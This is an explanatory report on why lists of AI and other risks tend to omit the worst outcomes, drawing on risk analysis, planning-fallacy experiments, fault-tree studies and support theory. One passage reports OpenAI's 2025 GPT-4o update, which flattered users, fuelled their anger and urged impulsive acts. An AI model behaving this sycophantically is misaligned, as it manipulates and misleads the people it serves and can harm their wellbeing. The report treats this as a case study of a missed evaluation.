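# Why lists of AI risks may leave out the worst outcomes, and methods for finding them

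## What it means for a list of failures to omit the worst one

Risk analysis is the study of how a plan, machine or institution could cause harm, and how likely each kind of harm is. Almost every method in the field starts with a list of possible outcomes. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems draw up such lists before they release a product, and governments and researchers do so for AI as a whole. The lists guide decisions about what to test and what to guard against. If they tend to omit the worst outcomes, decisions based on them will look safer than they are.

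Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The team lists five ways the launch could go: it runs to plan, few people sign up, the release slips by a month, the servers fail on the first day, or a newspaper mocks some of the answers. Four of the five are bad, so the team may well feel it has been realistic about the risks, but none is a disaster. The list leaves out the possibility that the chatbot tells people to stop taking a drug they need, and that some of them die before anyone notices the pattern.

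*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the usual frame for a list like this. It splits the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each line of the list holds a scenario, its probability and a measure of its damage, and the risk is the whole set of lines. Paté-Cornell, writing for the Hoover Institution (2025), still describes risk in terms of the probabilities and consequences of failure scenarios. The chatbot team has so far answered only the first of the three questions, and its answer leaves out a scenario.

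### The terms

The team's list is disjunctive, meaning that it gives alternative outcomes and the team expects at least one of them to happen. People misjudge such lists even when nothing is missing, which is a separate error from leaving an outcome out. *Regulatory Focus and the probability estimates* recounts Bar-Hillel's 1973 finding that people generally underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will occur.

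A failure mode is one specific way in which a system or plan can go wrong, such as the server crash. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm if other conditions hold. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a method of hazard analysis, gives the example of a nuclear plant. The release of radioactive material is the hazard, and whether anyone dies also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest town. A hazard can exist when no part is broken. A crew can fly a working aircraft into a hillside, and the chatbot can give its fatal answer while every server is working. Analysts who search only for technical faults may leave such cases off their lists.

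Severity is how much harm an outcome would do if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. The worst case is the most severe outcome that nobody can rule out, however unlikely. The UK government's register of 95 risks, for example, scores impact and likelihood on separate five-point scales (*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, 2026). A future pandemic and a national power outage both get the top impact score, although the government puts the likelihood of the pandemic at 5–25% and rates that of the outage as low.

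A list is complete if it names every outcome that matters for the decision at hand. Kaplan (1997) asked for more, adding a small "c", for "complete", to his notation for the set of scenarios to stress that analysts want all the possible ones. The looser definition is easier to work with and closer to what regulators do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for example, tells its staff and the plants it licenses to compare the scope of a reactor's risk model with the scope the application needs. A list can be made complete on paper by adding a catch-all category, "anything else", for every outcome not named.

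A risk catalogue is a published list or classification of AI risks. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, and a benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of questions.

### Four points at which a worst case can drop out

The simplest reason a list omits the worst failure is that nobody writing it thought of that failure. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) uses the term "black swans" for extreme events that surprise people given what they know and believe. It separates events unknown to everybody from those that other people knew about but the analysts did not. A hospital pharmacist could probably have named the chatbot team's missing outcome within minutes, so the remedy in that case is to include a pharmacist in the analysis. When nobody knows of the danger, the remaining option is to build slack into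 the design. The NRC, for example, relies on measures such as safety margins to cover gaps in its risk models that no one can identify.

The worst case can also be hidden inside a vague category. The chatbot team's newspaper story was about bad answers, which range from embarrassing to lethal, but the team pictured only an embarrassing one. Kaplan and Garrick noted that what analysts call a scenario is nearly always a category. Their example is "pipe break", which covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each causing a different amount of damage. A category can be too vague even when its wording sounds alarming. Leveson and Thomas warn against entries such as "aircraft experiences an unsafe state", because analysts who write them then struggle with the rest of the analysis and miss important cases. The remedy is unpacking, which means replacing a broad category with the specific outcomes it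 contains.

A catch-all category is the vaguest entry on a list. Kaplan and Garrick defended it by arguing that it replaces an anxious question, "What about the things you haven't thought of?", with one that people can reason about, "What probability should 'other' have?" That is useful, but their scheme also requires a damage figure for every line, and "anything else" doesn't suggest one. If the chatbot team gives the category a 1% chance and assumes that an unnamed outcome will do about as much harm as a typical named one, adding the category doesn't change the team's estimate.

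Sometimes a person names the outcome, but the group dismisses it as implausible. This is Aven's remaining kind of black swan, an event that people do not believe will occur because they judge its probability to be negligible. Offshore Norge, the Norwegian offshore industry's association, has a plainer version that covers events people had ignored as well as those they thought unrealistic. The NRC says reactor modellers also leave things out because they believe the contribution to risk is negligible, and at times simply because they lack the resources for a complete model. The agency's answer is a bounding analysis, which uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions to test whether the missing item could matter.

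Planners can dismiss an outcome as a matter of deliberate policy. The UK government plans around a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of each risk after highly unlikely extremes are excluded. In the scenario for a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, half the population falls ill, though according to the guide the true share could be higher. Excluding the extremes keeps planning proportionate, which is fair, since no country can stockpile for everything. But a "reasonable worst case" is by design milder than the worst case as defined above, and a reader who confuses the two will think the list covers more extreme outcomes than it does. A sensible remedy is to record the dismissed outcome with its estimated probability and the reason for dismissing it, so that someone can reconsider it when the evidence changes.

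Finally, developers can list an outcome but never test for it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. The company had discussed the risk internally for some time, and its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But no evaluation in the release process tracked it. The existing evaluations and a trial with a small number of users showed good results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Within days the company began to withdraw the update, and it started adding sycophancy evaluations to the release process.

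Sycophancy was hardly the worst thing an AI model could do, although OpenAI itself linked it to mental health and emotional over-reliance. The case matters here because the usual advice, to brainstorm more risks, would only have produced an item that staff had already discussed. They needed a test that could stop the launch. For other omissions, too, the remedy depends on the stage at which the risk was left out. A better test suite does little for a danger that no one has thought of, and consulting more experts won't help much if the group then dismisses their suggestions as far-fetched.

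### Why one omission can outweigh the rest of the list

Suppose the chatbot team assigns a loss to each of the five outcomes, in any unit, and assumes that exactly one will happen, with all five equally likely. The average loss is 5. Now suppose the team adds the missing outcome, with a 1% chance and a loss of 1,000, and reduces the other chances slightly to make room.

| Outcome | Loss | Chance on the team's list | Chance with the missing outcome added |
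|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to plan | 0 | 20% | 19.8% |
| Few people sign up | 2 | 20% | 19.8% |
| Release slips by a month | 5 | 20% | 19.8% |
| Servers fail on the first day | 8 | 20% | 19.8% |
| Newspaper mocks the answers | 10 | 20% | 19.8% |
| Fatal advice | 1,000 | absent | 1% |
| **Expected loss** | | **5** | **14.95** |

The expected loss is the sum of each loss multiplied by its chance. With the fatal advice included, it is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 15, three times the team's figure. Leaving out the fatal advice therefore makes the estimate almost 10 too low. If the team had also forgotten the newspaper story, the worst item it did list, the remaining four would average 3.75, which would lower its estimate by only another 1.25.

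In general, an omitted outcome with probability *p* and loss *L* raises the expected loss by *p* × (*L* − 5). At one chance in 200, the fatal advice still roughly doubles the team's estimate, while at one in a million it adds about a thousandth of a unit, which is negligible. A single omission can therefore outweigh everything on a list, but this arithmetic is not evidence that real lists contain omissions of that size.

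Kaplan and Garrick would object to stopping at the average, because multiplying probability by consequence treats a rare catastrophe and a common nuisance as the same. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 has the same expected value as a certain loss of 10, but few people would be indifferent between them. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a risk curve, for which the analyst orders the outcomes by severity and, for each level of damage, adds up the chances of everything at least that bad. On the team's list, the chance of losing 10 or more is 20%, and the curve ends there. Including the missing outcome raises that chance to 20.8% and extends the curve to a 1% chance of losing 1,000. The curve hardly changes over the range the team was looking at, which is part of why such an omission is hard to spot from the list alone, where every entry may be accurate.

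### The strong claim and the weak claim

The weak claim, which is easy to accept, is that every list of failures has gaps. Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase a critic of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American assessment of nuclear accident risk, who argued that the true list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so the danger lies in whatever the analysts failed to think of. Kaplan and Garrick agree that risk analysis has this limitation, but they reject the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because a risk analysis of any alternative would have the same limitation. The weak claim doesn't imply that gaps are more likely in one place than another.

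This report examines a stronger claim, that people omit unfavourable outcomes more often than equally unlikely favourable or neutral ones. The outcomes must be equally unlikely because most disasters are rare, and a team that drops everything below a 2% chance will drop those disasters simply because they are rare. Supporting the strong claim requires matching outcomes on probability and counting how often each is left out. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that a national health service adopts the chatbot in its first week. If 90 teams in 100 leave out the deaths and 90 leave out the adoption, the counts support only the weak claim. If 90 leave out the deaths but only 50 leave out the adoption, the counts give some support to the strong claim.

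Which claim matters depends on what the list is for. If the windfall is worth a gain of 1,000, the true average is 4.9, and a team that overlooks both extremes still gets it nearly right because the two errors nearly cancel. Its risk curve, however, is as wrong as before. The strong claim is therefore the one that matters to someone who wants an unbiased forecast, but someone whose job is to prevent deaths has a problem even if only the weak claim is true.

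Many safety documents list only failures, with no good outcomes to compare them with. For those documents, the closest question is whether severe failures are omitted more often than mild ones of the same probability, and its answer could be different. The strong claim has no established name, and no published experiment appears to have tested either form of it directly. Most of the evidence comes from research on related questions.

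There are four competing views of these omissions. The first is that people leave out bad outcomes because they hope for good ones. This would fit the finding in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) that plans for completing a task normally resemble best-case scenarios. The second is that people leave out whatever nothing prompts them to recall, good or bad. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) found people "quite insensitive" to what was missing from a diagram of reasons why a car fails to start. The third view, held by sceptics, is that worst cases already receive too much attention. They can cite *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), which found that participants tended to overestimate how often the rarer causes of death occur. The fourth is that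 no list of failures can be complete, whatever the psychology of its writers, so planners should spend less effort on perfecting the list and more on surviving the failures it omits.

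## The view that people leave out bad outcomes because they hope for good ones

On the motivational view, the chatbot team left out the deaths because it wanted the launch to go well. Hope could keep people from thinking of a bad outcome at all, or it could lead them to think of it and then dismiss it as far-fetched. Most of the evidence concerns people finishing tasks late. This is very different from fatal medical advice, but researchers can check a predicted date against a real one, which they can't do for most disasters.

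### Plans without setbacks

People tend to believe that their own project will run to plan even when they know that most similar projects have run late. Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. For example, planners in 1957 expected the Sydney Opera House to be completed in 1963 for $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Promoters of such projects sometimes give low estimates on purpose to win approval, so Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, studied students, who did not have that motive.

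Researchers asked 37 students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would submit it. The 33 who finished had predicted an average of 33.9 days but took 55.5. The other four still hadn't submitted when the researchers stopped counting two semesters later. The students had also predicted a date assuming everything went as badly as possible. These worst-case dates were 48.6 days away on average, and fewer than half of the students met their own.

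In a second study, the researchers told only some participants that they would check the predictions. Both groups were equally optimistic, which suggests that students don't give early dates to look good. In a third study, 78 students said their thoughts aloud while they predicted when they would finish an assignment. In the 67 recordings that were clear enough to use, 71% of the thoughts were plans for doing the work, 3% were about obstacles, and 1% were about problems with past assignments. On average, the students were 83.5% sure they would meet their dates, and 44% of them did.

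Reminding people of their record did little to correct their predictions. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer exercise and asked them to predict when they would finish it. Some first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work, which was within about a day, but they still predicted too early a date. The average error disappeared only in a group that also had to describe how they might end up finishing the new exercise at their usual time. Individual predictions in that group were still no more accurate, because some students now predicted too late a date.

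None of this shows that hope is responsible. Buehler and colleagues attributed much of the error to attention. In their account, people planning a job construct a story in which it gets done, and past delays don't fit easily into that story. They also suggested that hope plays a part, with people most inclined to dismiss their record when they dislike what it implies. Consistent with this, the students explained their own past lateness by more temporary and specific causes than they gave for a friend's.

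### Asking for a second and a third version

Newby-Clark and colleagues, including all three researchers from the thesis study, tried making people write the setbacks down. In their first experiment, 78 students each chose an assignment due within three weeks and described how they would complete it. The researchers randomly told some to assume that everything would go as well as it could, and others that everything would go as badly as it could. The rest got no such instruction, and the researchers called their accounts realistic scenarios. Coders then counted the future problems in each account, such as a computer crash that wipes out the data.

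The realistic scenarios contained 0.48 problems on average, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 0.13 in the best-case scenarios. The worst-case scenarios contained 5.85. Students could think of almost six problems when instructed to, so ignorance can't explain why their realistic scenarios contained so few.

Writing a worst case made no detectable difference to what the students then expected. All three groups predicted that they would finish a day or more before the deadline, and on average they finished almost exactly on it. Nobody expected to miss the deadline, but 15 students (20%) missed it. The students had some reason to ignore the worst cases, because outside raters also found those scenarios less plausible than the others, and the dates in them were too late by about as much as the best-case dates were too early.

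The second experiment no longer asked for extreme scenarios. Each of 107 students described how they would complete an assignment. The researchers then asked them twice to imagine that events had not gone that way and to describe how things might turn out differently. Each version only had to differ from the earlier ones.

| | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems mentioned | 0.97 | 1.88 | 1.75 |
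| Optimism, as rated by outsiders (1–10) | 7.41 | 5.38 | 5.39 |
| Finishing date in the scenario (days before deadline) | 1.87 | 1.66 | 0.88 |
| Plausibility, as rated by the student (0–10) | 7.97 | 4.94 | 3.03 |

This is the closest available test of the claim about lists of alternatives. The students wrote several versions of the future, as the chatbot team did, and nobody told them whether the versions should be good or bad. The researchers counted the problems in each version. The students mentioned about a third as many problems as people in the first experiment who were asked to describe the worst case. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different students, and because asking for the worst case is close to asking for many problems.

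The results also give a sceptic some support, because the second and third versions were clearly gloomier than the first. Asking for alternatives did move people towards bad outcomes, but not very far. Even in the third version, students predicted on average that they would finish most of a day early. Of the 92 students whose finishing dates the researchers could obtain, 13 (14%) missed the deadline, and only one had predicted doing so.

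The students' response to the third version is more troubling for anyone who hopes that a longer list will fix the problem. Taken together, the 92 students' third versions implied finishing 0.94 days before the deadline, very close to the true average of 0.98. But the students rated this version the least plausible of the three, and their final predictions followed the first. Of the four points at which a worst case can drop out, this looks more like dismissal than a failure to think of the outcome.

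The third experiment tested whether the first version had more influence only because it came first. Students wrote a best case and a worst case in either order, while a control group wrote neither. Final predictions did not differ reliably between the groups. They tracked the best-case dates whichever scenario came first, although the worst-case dates were closer to the actual dates on average.

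### One's own tax return and somebody else's

In all three experiments, students found the pessimistic scenarios less plausible than the optimistic ones, and may have ignored them for that reason alone. The fourth experiment varied optimism and plausibility separately. About five weeks before the Canadian tax deadline, researchers asked 98 students who had returns to file to write a scenario that was either optimistic, with the return mailed on 2 April, or pessimistic, with the return mailed on the last day, 30 April. They also told each student to make the events either highly likely or highly unlikely. As a cover story, they said that other people would later judge whether the scenarios were authentic. The students then predicted when they would actually file.

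In the fifth experiment, the researchers gave each scenario to a different student, along with the instructions its writer had received, and asked that student to predict when the writer would file. The table gives the average predictions in days before the deadline.

| Scenario | Writer's prediction for own return | Reader's prediction for the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, plausible | 19.5 | 24.3 |
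| Optimistic, implausible | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| Pessimistic, plausible | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Pessimistic, implausible | 15.8 | 9.3 |

Writers predicted an earlier date after a plausible optimistic story than after an implausible one, but the plausibility of a pessimistic story made no reliable difference. A student could describe a delay, agree that it was quite likely, and still expect to file about two weeks early. Readers, by contrast, predicted dates about 15 days closer to the deadline after pessimistic stories than after optimistic ones. Newby-Clark and colleagues concluded that people disregard bad scenarios when they have a stake in the result. This contrast between writers and readers is the strongest evidence for the motivational view.

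This evidence isn't conclusive, because the effect of plausibility on the writers only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .05). Writers and readers may also have differed for reasons other than motive. Writers know their own habits and schedules, and know that they invented the story because they were told to. Readers have little besides the story to go on, so they would naturally rely on it more. Newby-Clark and colleagues acknowledged that the writers knew more, but argued that the steps in filing a tax return are familiar enough for readers to fill in the gaps.

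Buehler and colleagues, who ran the thesis study, had found a similar difference between insiders and outsiders. In their last study, they gave 123 observers details of students doing the computer exercise. The observers expected the work to take 8.5 days, while the students predicted 5.5 and actually took 6.8. The observers were also about four times as likely as the students to mention possible problems. That result is more directly relevant to lists, because the observers thought of obstacles themselves instead of reading about them.

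If a company had outsiders write its list of failures, the list would probably include more bad outcomes, but the estimates would not necessarily be better. The observers in the computer study were too pessimistic by slightly more than the students were too optimistic. Readers of the pessimistic tax stories predicted that the writers would file about 6 days before the deadline, but those writers filed more than 13 days before it.

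*Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) reviews earlier attempts to make insiders think harder about obstacles and reports mixed success. In some studies, people predicted later dates after a prompt to consider what might go wrong, and in others their predictions didn't change. Wiese and colleagues suggest that people who consider obstacles directly may explain them away because they want to finish soon. They instead had participants start from the finished task and work back to the present. (Pre-mortems also start from the end, but the end is a failure.) In four experiments this produced later predictions than ordinary planning, and in the one that checked real finishing dates it reduced the optimistic bias. Presumably people wanted to finish just as much whichever way they planned, so at least part of the bias must come from how they plan.

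### Whether wanting an outcome makes it seem likelier

If hope distorts judgement in general, it should do so even for events that nobody can influence. Surveys seem to support this, but they don't isolate the effect of hope. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. People may also come to favour the candidate they expect to win, or form both opinions from the same news. To rule out these explanations, a researcher has to control which outcome people want.

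*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviews experiments that varied whether an outcome was desirable, most of them games of chance. In the earliest, from 1951, children drew from packs of cards after learning what share of each pack were picture cards. When the share was one in ten, almost half of the children expected to draw a picture card if it won a point, and none did if it lost a point. The effect was much smaller in adults. Across 12 adult samples, the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when it was desirable as when it was undesirable.

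The effect vanished when researchers asked for a probability or a degree of confidence instead of a yes-or-no prediction. The average difference over nine samples was 0.01 standard deviations, although individual studies varied a good deal. Five samples from settings outside games of chance gave a difference of 0.20, which counts as small. In *The desirability bias in predictions*, Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) reported five experiments that support an explanation they call biased guessing. On this explanation, people who have to pick one outcome, and who see the options as about equally likely, guess the one they prefer, but their estimate of the chances can stay the same.

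The card experiments give little reason to expect that hope would have lowered the estimates if the chatbot team had asked each member for the probability of a fatal answer. Deciding whether an outcome belongs on a list is more like making a yes-or-no guess, and hope did affect those guesses. But the effect tended to be largest for events with a probability near one half, and most catastrophes are far less likely than that.

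Some evidence suggests that the effect is stronger outside the laboratory. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), who describe the question as still controversial after decades of research, studied football fans' predictions. According to their summary, reproduced on MindBlog (2011), the fans were as optimistic after four months of feedback as after four weeks, and their optimism was linked to how much they wanted the result. However, fans choose their own teams, so the finding depends on statistical controls, whereas researchers in the card experiments could choose which card won the prize.

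Krizan and Windschitl deliberately left out tasks that people can influence. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, which improves her chances, so it would be wrong to call her optimism a bias. Their results therefore don't contradict the findings on assignments and tax returns, but they do raise the possibility that those findings have more to do with a sense of control than with hope. Newby-Clark and colleagues suspected this too. They noted that people in earlier studies did change their forecasts after imagining an unwelcome election result or explaining why a job search might fail, and that people have less control over elections and job searches than over their own homework. A student who expects to borrow a friend's computer if her own breaks has a reason to leave the breakdown out of her forecast. The chatbot team is in a similar position because it can fix faults and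 may assume that it would catch a dangerous answer in time.

### The dispute over unrealistic optimism

The most widely known evidence for hopeful thinking comes from asking people to compare themselves with others. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, Weinstein (1980) asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they rated themselves more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. Psychologists took this as proof of bias, since a whole group can't be below its own average risk. They found the same pattern for many other hazards.

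Harris and Hahn (2011) argued that people with no bias can produce the same pattern. Suppose that 5 people in 100 will get a certain disease, and that everyone knows whether they will be among them. They rate their own risk on a scale from −3 (much lower than average) to +3 (much higher). The 95 healthy people have a risk of zero where the average is 5%, so each answers −1. The other five are certain to fall ill, so each answers +3. The group's average is (95 × −1 + 5 × 3) / 100, or −0.8. The group looks optimistic even though every answer is correct, because the scale cannot show how far above average the five people's risk is.

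The same arithmetic makes the group look pessimistic if the disease is replaced with a prize that 5 people in 100 will win. Krizan and Windschitl also cite research that explains both patterns by self-centred attention. Someone who compares her chances with the average person's thinks mainly about her own, and a rare event seems unlikely to happen to her, whether an illness or a windfall. Either explanation matters for the strong claim, which compares bad outcomes with equally unlikely good ones. If people underrate the chances of both rare disasters and rare windfalls, a study that covers only disasters will make it look as if they are hoping for good outcomes.

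Defenders of this research reply that the statistical problems are less serious than they seem and affect only one way of measuring optimism. The second point is strong, because the thesis students didn't rate themselves against anybody else. They named a date, and the course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived. On average, they predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, a gap that can't be a product of the rating scale.

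That reply supports the existence of the bias, but it doesn't show that people's wishes cause it. In *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) ran five studies designed to avoid the statistical artefacts and found no evidence of a bias caused by what people wanted. Comparative ratings therefore add little support for the motivational explanation, which has to rest mainly on the difference between the tax writers and their readers.

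### From late assignments to disasters

All of the planning experiments described here used students, mostly with school work, and Newby-Clark and colleagues noted limits on how far their results generalize. Every task had a deadline, which almost everybody expected to meet. Each student worked alone, so the results may not hold for groups. Nobody used a formal procedure for considering many contingencies, as the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell did, reportedly with success. The students also didn't know, when they made their predictions, that they would later be asked when they had finished, although earlier evidence suggested that this made little difference.

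The stakes were also low. Buehler and colleagues remark that participants in the computer exercise had little to lose by being too hopeful, as long as they met the deadline. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but they would also give people more reason to hope. The thesis students were the only group with something serious at risk, since a student who hands in a thesis months late can lose a job. Their error was the largest of all, about three weeks, which gives little reason to think that higher stakes make predictions more accurate.

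Missing a deadline is also a common and familiar failure. Between 14% and 22% of the students missed theirs, depending on the experiment, and most had surely been late with something before, so they were ignoring an outcome they knew well. A team listing the ways its product could kill people may have no experience of such outcomes, and the planning studies provide little evidence about whether hope would stop the team from imagining them.

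Finally, the coders counted the problems in each scenario but didn't rate their severity, so one lost textbook would have scored the same as one house fire. They also counted statements about things that would help the work, but these included ordinary steps such as going to the computer lab. The count therefore doesn't measure how often people mentioned lucky events as improbable as a crash. A student who left out the house fire may also have left out a surprise extension. Testing the strong claim would require a version of the second experiment that compared setbacks with equally improbable lucky breaks.

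## The view that people leave out whatever they are not prompted to recall

A student who leaves a computer crash out of her plan may be hoping to avoid one, or she may not have thought of it. On the memory view, people judge a situation by the outcomes they happen to think of, which depend on their experience and on how they are asked. They leave out all other outcomes, whether good, bad or neutral. This view can also explain why students in the planning studies by Newby-Clark and colleagues listed almost six problems each when asked for a worst case, since the request itself may have prompted them to think of those problems.

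The evidence for the memory view comes mostly from people who had no stake in the answer, so hope can't explain their mistakes.

### A car that fails to start

Fischhoff and colleagues showed college students a fault tree (a diagram that sorts the ways something can fail into branches) of the reasons a car might not start. The full version had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students saw a version without three of the named branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the average answers, shown here as percentages.

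| Branch | Full diagram (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29 students) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
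| *Correct figure for "other"* | | *46.8* | *61.1* |

A dash marks a branch that the researchers had removed.

Removing a cause from the diagram doesn't stop it from making cars fail, so the students who saw a shorter version should have added the missing share to "other". The "correct" figures in the table assume they agreed with the students who saw the full diagram. For instance, with starting, ignition and mischief removed, "other" should have been 7.8 + 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1, or 46.8%. The students put 14% there and gave most of the rest to the causes they could see.

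The missing causes were familiar ones, since students who saw the full diagram attributed a third of all failures to the starting and ignition systems. Nobody had a reason to want the cause to be a flat battery rather than a faulty ignition, and the instructions warned that the list of branches was probably incomplete. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. This second result is more worrying for anyone who uses a list to decide whether a product is safe.

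The researchers repeated the exercise with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. The 13 who saw the full diagram assigned 6% to "other". The 16 who saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches should have assigned 44.1% to "other", but assigned 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", while students with the same diagram moved about 16%. The groups were small, though, and the mechanics still failed to account for more than half of the missing share.

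Students gave a branch about the same share of the blame whether they saw only its name or also the specific faults under it. But they gave the same set of problems about 30% more of the blame when it was presented as two branches instead of one. For the chatbot team, this suggests that adding the line "fatal advice", even with no detail, would help more than adding another page of notes on server crashes.

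### Why the catch-all stays too small

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that trust in the diagram accounted for none of the underestimate, even though participants had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree should contain. The students may have reasonably assumed that whoever drew the diagram included the main causes, which would justify a low estimate for "other". Russo and Kolzow called this explanation credibility and tested it by varying how believable the cover story was.

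Russo and Kolzow also tested availability, or how easily something comes to mind, by observing which causes people could generate. They found that it was a broad threat to estimates of this kind. Ambiguity about where a cause belongs made the problem worse whenever a tree's designers couldn't remove it. For example, someone might think of a corroded wire but count it under "battery" when the designer would have put it under "ignition". Part of the share missing from "other" may therefore reflect disagreement about how to categorize causes rather than forgetting.

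### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account of such results. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, written *s*, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If exactly one of A and B must be true, the judged probability of A is its share of the total:

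*P*(A, B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

A further assumption concerns broad categories. Suppose that category C consists of the outcomes C₁ and C₂. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, write the assumption as:

*s*(C) ≤ *s*(C₁ or C₂) ≤ *s*(C₁) + *s*(C₂)

People generally give a category the least support when they see only its name. Listing its members can increase support by reminding people of possibilities or drawing attention to ones they had neglected, and having people judge each member separately can increase the total further.

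Suppose the outcomes on a team's list have a combined support of 9, and "anything else" has a support of 1. The team gives "anything else" a probability of 1 / (9 + 1), or 10%. Someone then replaces "anything else" with three specific outcomes, each with a support of 1. Together they get 3 / (9 + 3), or 25%, although nothing about the product has changed. The theory describes how people judge probabilities, so it can't be used to determine which figure is right. If the true chance of an outcome outside the original list is 1%, unpacking has made the estimate worse.

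Koehler and colleagues measure the loss with a weight, *w*, which is the support for the unnamed remainder divided by the summed support for its parts. In the example, *w* is one third. The same calculation works for the car study if support for the visible branches stayed the same. The causes that belonged in "other" on one shortened diagram had odds against the rest of 46.8 to 53.2, or 0.88, with the full diagram and 14 to 86, or 0.16, with the shortened one. Dividing the second odds by the first gives a *w* of about 0.19, and the other shortened diagram gives almost exactly the same value. These causes therefore received less than a fifth of the support they had when most of them were listed. For the mechanics, *w* was about 0.35.

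Koehler and colleagues proposed that the weight also falls as support for the outcome in question, A, rises: *w* = 1 − *b* × *s*(A), where *b* is a positive constant. Suppose A is the expected outcome, *b* is 0.05 and the alternatives have a summed support of 4. If A also has a support of 4, *w* is 0.8 and the alternatives get a probability of 3.2 / 7.2, or 44%, instead of 50% without discounting. If A has a support of 12, *w* drops to 0.4 and the alternatives get 12% instead of 25%.

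*Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) illustrates the idea with an election. Someone judging whether a popular incumbent will win may look for reasons why he might lose, without considering the case for each challenger. A team with good evidence that its launch will run to plan could overlook the other possible outcomes in the same way. Its forecast would look like wishful thinking even if nobody on the team cared how the launch went.

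The effect appears even when people have little reason to care about the answer. Koehler and colleagues asked 115 Stanford students and staff to estimate the probabilities of other students' majors from a course each student had taken. Every student majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but for 108 participants the total was higher.

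### Good and bad outcomes for the same patient

Medical judgements come closer to the comparison that the strong claim requires. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician estimated the probability of just one outcome. The averages were:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
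|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| **Total** | **164%** |

The outcomes cover every possibility and can't overlap, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. All four estimates were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. As the memory view predicts, naming an outcome raised the physicians' estimate of its probability, whether the outcome was death within days or survival for another decade. However, the outcomes weren't equally likely, and the physicians didn't have to think of them. The experiment shows that people give too much weight to the outcomes listed for them, but it doesn't show which outcomes they would have listed themselves.

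Redelmeier and colleagues argue that the physicians did not take the question as a hint that the outcome was likely, because they knew their colleagues were judging other outcomes. The effect also appears when people know that chance picked the outcome. When people estimated the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of the participant's own phone number, the average estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%. But people don't inflate every outcome they judge. When there are only two possibilities, there are no unmentioned outcomes to overlook. Some medical students judged the chance that the heart patient would survive his hospital stay, and others judged the chance that he would die during it. Their average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost 100%.

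Leaving possibilities unnamed can also affect what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the same facts about a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache, and said that many diagnoses were possible. For half the students, they named only sinusitis, which doesn't normally call for a brain scan. For the others, they also named four conditions more serious than sinusitis, including bleeding around the brain. Of the students who read only about sinusitis, 20% recommended a scan, compared with 32% of the others.

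But higher estimates don't always change decisions. In *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), a study of travel choices, unpacking raised people's estimates of CO2 emissions but had no direct effect on whether they switched.

### A catch-all in the field

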